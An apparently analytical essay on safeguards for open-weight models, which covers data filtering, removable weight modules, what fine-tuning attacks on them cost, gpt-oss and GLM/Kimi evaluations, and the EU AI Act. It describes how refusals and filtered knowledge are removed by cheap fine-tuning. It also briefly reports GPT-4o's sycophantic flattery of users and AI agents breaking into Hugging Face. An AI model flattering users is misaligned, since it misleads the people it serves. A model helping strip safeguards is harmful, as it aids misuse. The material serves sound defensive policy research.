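The advantage was much smaller under attack. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues. Undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much wider gap between document filtering and defences added afterwards, so its size depends on the experiment.

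Token removal also made refusal training work better. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and refuses questions about it, though fine-tuning would easily remove the refusals.

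In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded documents in training. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. In a model with about a billion weights, undoing this safeguard took 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone.

Both attacks needed very little text, though. They overcame document filtering after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, and suppression after 2.09 million. Each attack ended when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, which may be much easier than regaining the ability to answer medical questions. After a considerably longer attack, the suppressed model was still worse than the document-filtered one at answering medical questions.

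### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

Filters depend on good labels, and a large model may learn from the dangerous text they miss. Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls which weights store it, so that the developer can delete them afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed this approach, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that works better when labels are missing. They reserve a few per cent of each layer for the dangerous subject and treat each training text according to its label.

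| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Retain domain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rule for the retain domain prepares the model for this by making it work without those weights during training.

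Unlabelled texts can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain and leaving a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

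They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Reaching the same general knowledge took about 5–6% more computing than ordinary training. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU and 325–350 after filtering. The method therefore seems about as hard to undo as filtering, with the advantage that it works with less complete labels.

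It also gives the developer two models from one training run. The developer can keep the full model, which contains the dangerous knowledge, on its own computers for vetted users such as vaccine researchers, and publish a copy with the reserved weights deleted. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model or later train the filtered one on the dangerous subject.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend this to several subjects at once. They added four removable modules to a model with 800 million weights, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run replaced five separate filtered models. The developer can keep any combination of the modules, which makes 16 possible versions.

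Like Shilov and colleagues, they found that the method still works well when some labels are missing. When they labelled only half the data, deleting the modules reduced the model's ability in those subjects to that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering reduced it only to that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

Roland and colleagues suggest removing modules before an open-weight release. The developer would have to delete them from the published file, since anyone with the weights could turn a disabled module back on. It is unclear how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, but they used only about half a million tokens for each subject, far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

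### How a 10,000-step defence can cost $50 to undo

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured the dollar cost of an attack. A protein language model reads chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as a language model reads text. It learns by predicting hidden amino acids, and biologists use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

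The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

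They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. In the most expensive case, this took 12–20 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47–79. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker who wanted the viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for about $50, and certainly for under $100. The estimate is low even though the defence lasts 10,000 steps, because each step involves little work. In that attack, each step processed 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and all 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used to train the model.

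The cost is easy to check with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

An H200, the chip used in the attack, can do about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at a third of its top speed. At that rate, the job takes a little over ten hours and costs about $50 at $5 an hour.

This assumes that 10,000 steps are enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point, so full recovery might take longer, but even five times as many steps would cost only about $250. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost.

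They expect the data to be the larger obstacle. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, and dangerous material could be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

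How much protection this gives depends on how easily attackers can get the missing material elsewhere. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues think it reasonable to exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate. Documents that a text filter removes from a public web collection also stay public. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they had removed, so attackers would at least have to sort through the collection themselves. A filter probably protects best when the dangerous knowledge it removes is also scarce. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers and governments may also have to control access to the data or the models.

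### Where the studies disagree about scale

Three studies (Rathi and Radford; Roland and colleagues; Maiwald and colleagues) found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both get bigger. Roland and colleagues suggest this happens because small models improve at virology mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtered models can also do, while larger models gain more from facts found only in virology texts, which filtered models miss.

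Studies disagree about whether larger models are also harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, as developers normally do, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

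The choice of measure can reverse the answer even within a single experiment. The first row below gives Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering. The other rows follow from their ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight and the rule of thumb for computing.

| What it took to undo document filtering | 113 million weights | 1,030 million weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 | Down by about a quarter |
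| Share of original training tokens | 0.006% | 0.0005% | Down about 12-fold |
| Computing operations | 9 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Up about 7-fold |

An attacker has to find the tokens and pay for the computing, so the amounts of each matter more than the share of the original training they represent. The computing required rises with model size in both studies, largely because a bigger model uses more of it to process each token.

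Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens stayed flat or fell as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues report that it rose. In the protein study, the rise is clear between 150 million and 650 million weights but uncertain above that. The 650-million model needed 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the 3-billion model 14–24 × 10¹⁸. The larger model uses 4.1 times as many operations per token, and dividing its range by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9 × 10¹⁸, which overlaps with the smaller model's range. Proteins may also behave differently from medical text.

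Absolute numbers from different studies are not directly comparable. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to restore a filtered model's knowledge of biology, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 120,000 to restore another's knowledge of medicine. The models were similar in size, with 254 million and 224 million weights, and both studies stopped training when the filtered model predicted text on the subject as well as an unfiltered one. But Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that got each model to that point fastest, and medical papers share a style that a model may pick up quickly.

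None of these experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, while Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from material in its prompt.

### Which knowledge a developer can separate

Filtering should work best for precise facts that appear in a small number of recognizable documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower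 behaviours.

Specialist biology fits this description fairly well. It has its own vocabulary, so a list of terms could catch nearly all the relevant documents. In the protein study, removing data on some families of viruses mainly affected the model's knowledge of those families, so knowledge of one family did not easily make up for missing data on another.

Filtering out one subject still weakens a model's knowledge of related ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of their largest model, its loss on the correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and only 0.03 for general ones. Filtering out dangerous virology would probably weaken a model's grasp of ordinary virology too, as RMU did.

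Computer security is much harder to divide, because attackers and defenders need to understand the same weaknesses. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark built from 430 tasks involving vulnerable software, shows how close the two are. One example is a flaw in the programming language PHP, where poor handling of errors could let a program write outside its allotted memory. The benchmark asks a model to do three things with each flaw:

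1. Explain what is wrong and which part of the software is affected.
2. Write a demonstration that triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program.
3. Write an exploit that uses the flaw to run code or gain unauthorized access.

A defender needs an explanation of a security flaw, and often a demonstration, to confirm that the flaw is real and that a repair works. Writing an exploit builds on the same understanding, so a filter that removed everything needed for exploits would probably also ruin a model's ability to explain and demonstrate flaws.

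Offensive and defensive skills overlap in much more than finding flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), for example, likens scouting a target to monitoring threats, and writing malware to writing security tools. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that avoiding research on offensive skills could leave defenders unprepared for attackers who develop them anyway. But it calls for keeping this work in secure, well-governed research settings, so it hardly supports publishing the results as open weights.

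The same overlap affects training methods. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks dangerous material instead of removing it. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge, but cybersecurity also required about 3,000 questions on harmless security topics. Without them, the model tended to refuse harmless security questions too.

Deleting the cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built removed that subject and left the rest of the model largely intact, but the module did not separate attack from defence. They accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. A company that hosts the model can still switch the module on for security teams it has vetted. If it publishes a version without the module, a hospital that downloads that version to help protect its network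 won't get the defensive knowledge either.

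## Controls before and after the weights are released

A developer can't change or withdraw the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so publishing the weights is the last decision it fully controls. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. In late April, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. That August, OpenAI published the weights of another model,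 gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that it is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version but couldn't make people switch to it.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the fault in GPT-4o. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the measurements looked good and trial users liked it, so the company released the update. It recognized the problem only after watching the public use the update for two days. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the weights once they are published, but it can gain some of the same experience by hosting the model for a while first.

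### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing an open-weight model, developers had usually measured how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published model, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. So the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained their own versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

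OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions that the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, OpenAI's own danger threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

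Removing the refusals was easy and only slightly reduced the model's general ability. In biology, the modified model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own four tests, the modified model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. On further tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. Extra training in cybersecurity made hardly any difference. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

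Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but would not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also found that the model stayed below the High threshold, and the company published the weights.

The comparison with open rivals was cautious in that the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its lead. Other choices may have led them to underestimate the danger, since they had limited training data and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also testing a product that it wanted to release. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had described this conflict a year earlier, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. A developer that builds the strongest attack it can may discover a misuse it cannot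 prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They recommend leaving such tests to outsiders.

The cybersecurity result is also dated. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the model's failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches. One would expect later models to overcome these weaknesses first, whether or not anyone trained them to attack computers.

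The researchers acknowledge that comparing each new model with existing ones also allows small increases to add up. If a developer may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could all pass and together raise the best score by 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, as OpenAI had with its High threshold.

The study also includes some evidence on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Its o4-mini model had similar general abilities but had trained on the full amount. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect.

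This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may appear. A model trained on half of the biology papers has still been trained on many, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the documents on the topics they wanted to exclude. The researchers suggest that attackers might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology. That may be true of ordinary biology, but the comparison reveals little about what an attacker could gain by restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI removed.

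### Tests of open models in 2026

Government institutes have since tested several Chinese open-weight models, though less aggressively than OpenAI tested its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop working exploits in ten test tasks. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

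CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This matters little in cybersecurity, where the model already complied with requests for help with exploits. It leaves a large gap in biology, especially because CAISI measured whether the model answered questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how much a modified GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

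The timing was better for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while the weights were still private. Their hardest exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success suggests a danger to small, badly protected organizations more than to well-defended ones.

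Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay shows some caution, but two weeks is only long enough for certain kinds of safeguard. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Filtering the pretraining data would have meant building a new base, so Z.ai was left with measures applied after pretraining, such as refusal training, which are the easiest to undo.

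### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, so the gap between them matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also covers general ability.

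| Who measured it, and when | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

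The best open models seem to be between four and eight months behind. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The rise in the table between July and October doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two groups used different tests.

*How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth.

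A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in cybersecurity in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run any code it chose, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

None of these figures measures capability in dangerous biology. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. If open models followed eight months behind in biology too, they would have reached that level by March 2026. That is a guess, but it is hard to rule out without a public test.

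### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. Training operations are usually estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, so a model with 42 billion active weights, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, would exceed the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens.

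Developers of these models must do four main things, whether or not they publish the weights:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser might
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU
- track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intrusion and theft

The developer of an open-weight model can evaluate it before release but has difficulty tracking incidents afterwards. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer and uses it in an attack, the developer will find out only if a victim, a journalist or the police identify the model. Even then, the developer may be unable to remedy the problem. The Commission can require a company to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this would only close the official download page. Protecting the weights from theft also serves no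 purpose once the company has published them.

The Act barely regulates people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. The fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 1/1,800 of the original training tokens, or about 1/600 of that threshold. A lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists and small firms but still miss anyone who hid what they were doing.

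Lawmakers could instead demand more before release. Tse and colleagues argue that extra precautions should apply at a lower level of ability for open-weight models, because these lack the monitoring and access limits that reduce some of the risk from hosted models. This seems right, and notably, Z.ai helped write the paper. A voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber risk left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

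### Who can still act after release

After a developer has lost control of a model, others still have some, starting with the sites that distribute it. Hugging Face can take a model down, and it can see the files people upload, how they describe them and how often others download them, but not what anyone does with a copy. People can get around a removal by uploading the model again under another name, using a different site or sharing the file privately. Casper and colleagues think removal can still make a model much less accessible. It is probably most useful against versions that someone has already stripped of safeguards, since these save other people the work.

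Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people pay a company to run it for them instead of downloading the weights. The company can read requests, refuse them and close accounts, much as OpenAI can with its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. They argue that this is easier than building a model that refuses the right requests, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and at any attack that followed.

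A developer can try to arrange some of this through its licence. Very large companies that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others must first pass a security review by Z.ai, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. But licences only restrain people who obey them, and an attacker can avoid a hosting company's checks by running the model privately. A ransomware analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) expects criminals to run GLM-5.2 privately instead of buying illicit chatbots or stolen access to closed models. As a compromise, an attacker can rent bare computers, whose owner normally sees that a customer is paying but doesn't see the requests.

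Investigators may also want to know which model somebody used. If they have the model file, they can often tell, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the altered model still resembles the original. If they can only send questions to a website, they have to judge from the answers. If they have only a piece of text or a picture, they need the model to have left a mark in it. Tse and colleagues explain that open models seldom leave a reliable one. A hosting company can add a watermark as it produces each answer, but a private user can skip that step, and can remove a watermark built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Even after identifying the model, the police would still have to find the person who used it.

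Some later controls are run by people who have no connection with AI. Someone who wants to make a virus from a digital design may need to order DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But many countries don't require screening, so a buyer may find a company that doesn't do it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers also showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that existing screening software missed some of them. The researchers then worked with the software's makers to close most of the gap.

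### The argument for defending downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most protection against misuse should come from people like these, because a model seldom has enough information to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may read just like an ordinary work email about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites have the missing information, and they work equally well against emails that people write themselves.

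They make a similar argument about biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help one would be useless to biologists. The hard parts are getting materials, growing organisms and spreading them, and each gives other people a chance to notice.

The argument is strongest against refusals, which depend on judging what a user intends. It has less force against filtering knowledge out of the training data, which doesn't require judging intent but also withholds that knowledge from honest users. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some measures belong in the model and others around it, and that a general rule excluding either is unhelpful.

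Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

That view of organizations also makes downstream defence look harder. If institutions are slow to change, they will be slow to defend themselves, while a small criminal group has much less to reorganize. In a report by The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Papadatos, a critic, calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

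Some evidence supports the critic. Software makers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before the repaired program reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, which it did for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had cited work that found little added risk from open models in automated searches for security flaws, a finding that now needs revisiting. The remedy still lies with Firefox's makers, who can shorten the delay before repairs reach users. A safeguard in GLM-5.3 would not protect those users from the next model.

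### Harms without a dependable later barrier

For some harms, nobody is well placed to intervene after a model is released. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. Hash matching would miss these images because they are new, and people who willingly exchange them would not report them. A developer that leaves pornography and pictures of abuse out of the training data may prevent more of this harm than anyone who acts later.

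A pandemic is the other main example. Screening DNA orders helps prevent one, but it has gaps, and a single failure could be disastrous. This seems a good reason to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open models, though there is a serious argument that they can't provide much of the protection needed.

Nobody will spend more on undoing a safeguard than on training an equivalent model without one. The cost of training that model therefore limits how much protection the safeguard can provide, and that cost is falling. Suppose a model with dangerous biological abilities costs $10 million to train today. If better hardware cuts the cost by a factor of 1.4 each year, training an equivalent model will cost about $2.6 million in four years. If better training methods raise the yearly factor to 4.2, it will cost about $32,000.

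The cost of removing a weaker safeguard would fall too. To keep it above $10,000 for three years, a developer would need a safeguard that costs about $27,000 to remove today if the cost falls at the slower rate, or $740,000 if it falls at the faster one. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that removing the safeguard from the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about $50, excluding the data. Even $10,000 is not much to someone who can already pay for a laboratory.

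The faster rate may be too pessimistic for this purpose, since it describes how cheaply people can train new models, and better training methods won't necessarily make an old model easier to alter. The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding data and the skill needed to use it, though AI systems that can do such engineering work are reducing the need for that skill. Even so, the argument is a good reason to treat tamper resistance as a way to gain time, which governments could use to make DNA screening compulsory and prepare better for outbreaks.

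Making models hard to alter delays attackers only if nearly all developers of the most capable open models do it. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, so an attacker who finds one company's model too hard to alter can download another's.

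## Device scanning and safeguards in the weights compared

Device scanning and safeguards built into a model's weights are both hard to protect because they place a restriction inside something the user holds. A user who wants to remove the restriction can take the app or the model apart in private and spend as long on it as they like.

The likeness between device scanning and safeguards in a model's weights is limited in two ways. First, most users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. A child being groomed has no reason to disable a warning, and a hospital that downloads a model doesn't want to make a virus. Second, a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer, whereas a messaging app needs the company's servers, and the company can refuse to carry messages from an app it recognizes as altered.

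The table compares the two on six questions. For models it assumes data filtering, the most durable safeguard that researchers have tested so far.

| Question | Scanning on the user's device | Knowledge kept out of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it report anyone? | It can, depending on the design | No |
| Who pays for errors? | Someone wrongly accused | Someone who needed the missing knowledge |
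| Can it be updated? | Yes, through the app | Not in copies people already have |
| Does one break serve everyone? | Partly, and the company can respond | Yes, through a shared copy |
| Can outsiders check its targets? | Hardly, because the list is secret | Only if the developer describes the filter |
| Can it be widened? | Quickly, by changing a list | Slowly, by training a new model |

### Reports and errors

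A device scanner can report its user, though some, such as Apple's Communication Safety, only give warnings. A model trained without virology documents can't report anyone, and a user who asks it about viruses just gets a bad answer. The developer filtered the documents before training, and most of them came from the public web. The main privacy objection to scanning therefore doesn't apply to this filtering.

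The drawback of filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model is that it gives the police no leads. An image matched by device scanning sometimes leads them to a person who is abusing a child, but nobody finds out when someone asks a filtered model how to grow a pathogen.

Someone attacking a model's safeguards also loses very little when an attempt fails. Under Apple's design, an offender who altered pictures to avoid a match couldn't see whether the change had worked, and thirty failures could lead to a report to the authorities. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can look at the result, adjust the settings and try again, with no risk of discovery from the model itself. Even if a scanner and a safeguard were equally easy to defeat in theory, I'd expect the scanner to deter more people.

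Errors also affect different people. In one test, more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged were not about the unwanted topics. If that held throughout the training data, their strictest filter wrongly discarded about 4.7% of all documents. A scanner with the same false-alarm rate would flag 47 million innocent pictures in every billion. The filtered model still kept nearly all its general knowledge, presumably because other documents contained much of the same information. But a single false alarm from a scanner can expose someone's private photo to a stranger or make them lose an account.

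Filtering can also hinder legitimate work even when it removes only what the developer intended. A vaccine researcher may need exactly the virology that was removed. The researcher may not notice the gap, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered health questions with fluent nonsense, whereas someone whose account has been closed at least knows that something went wrong. Still, the researcher can turn to a textbook or to a hosted model that offers vetted access, while a person under investigation has no such easy remedy.

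### Updates and shared breaks

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records that the charity added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list that year, or about 870 a day. A scanner on a phone could start looking for each day's additions as soon as the phone received the new list. By contrast, if biologists discover after a model's release that a seemingly harmless topic is dangerous, the developer can only leave it out of the next model.

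Critics of scanning worry that a government could demand such updates. The owner of a downloaded model doesn't have this worry, because nobody can remotely delete knowledge from the model.

One person can defeat a safeguard in a model's weights by restoring the missing knowledge, then upload the altered file for others to download. The attack can cost as little as about $50 in computing for the *Deep Ignorance* models, and later users don't have to pay that again. People already share modified image models this way. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that one dark-web forum offered 202 modified models in December 2025, including some made to depict identified victims of abuse.

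A modified messaging app is harder to share usefully than an altered model, because each offender has to install it, trust the stranger who made it, and replace it when the company changes its system. If the official app checks pictures both before sending and after receipt, both people need the modified version. A tool that alters pictures so they no longer match the list would spread more easily, because it works with the official app. The company could counter that tool with a new hash function, but the developer of an open-weight model can't counter an altered copy.

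Building the scanner into the operating system would make it even harder to avoid, because switching messaging apps would no longer help. The user would have to replace the operating system or use a different device. Such a scanner could also reach everything stored on the phone, so the version that offenders would find hardest to evade is also the one a government could most easily abuse. The closest equivalent for AI would be a computer that blocked altered models from running, which would give its manufacturer control over what people run on their own machines.

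### Checking what a restriction targets

Hash lists stay secret because nobody may publish the images behind them, although cryptographic proofs could at least show who approved a list. A text filter doesn't need the same secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues described theirs in enough detail for a biologist to question its choice of terms, such as "bioinformatics".

O'Brien and colleagues found that commercial developers disclose much less about their filters. Ball and Hackemann (2026) also note in *Position* that companies often keep private their models' training data and their policies for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. Developers have a good reason to withhold the documents they removed, since an attacker could use them as a reading list, but this doesn't explain why they can't name the subjects.

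Outsiders can also test a model by questioning it. Someone who suspects that a developer has removed the history of a protest from a model can ask it about the protest and compare the answer with other models' answers. Apple's users couldn't have tested its scanning this way with a picture, because the phone would have hidden any match from them. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of this kind that cover political subjects worldwide, because existing ones mostly cover narrow areas such as Chinese censorship or historical figures.

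Such tests detect refusals more easily than gaps in knowledge. A refusal is obvious, but a model may lack information about an event only because it is small or badly trained. Data filtering could therefore be the hardest form of censorship to prove, and testers must first think to ask about the event.

### Widening a restriction to other targets

Abelson and colleagues feared that governments would turn a scanner for abuse images on their critics. Ball and Hackemann make a related argument about AI, which goes roughly like this:

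1. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb work just as well on history or political opinion.
2. Whoever trains the model chooses what to suppress, and a government can dictate that choice.
3. People increasingly get their information from AI. In a survey of six countries, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.
4. A few companies make most of the leading models, so one decision can affect a very large number of people.
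5. Better alignment methods therefore also give censors better tools.

They count something as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. With this definition, they don't have to settle every dispute about the limits of free speech.

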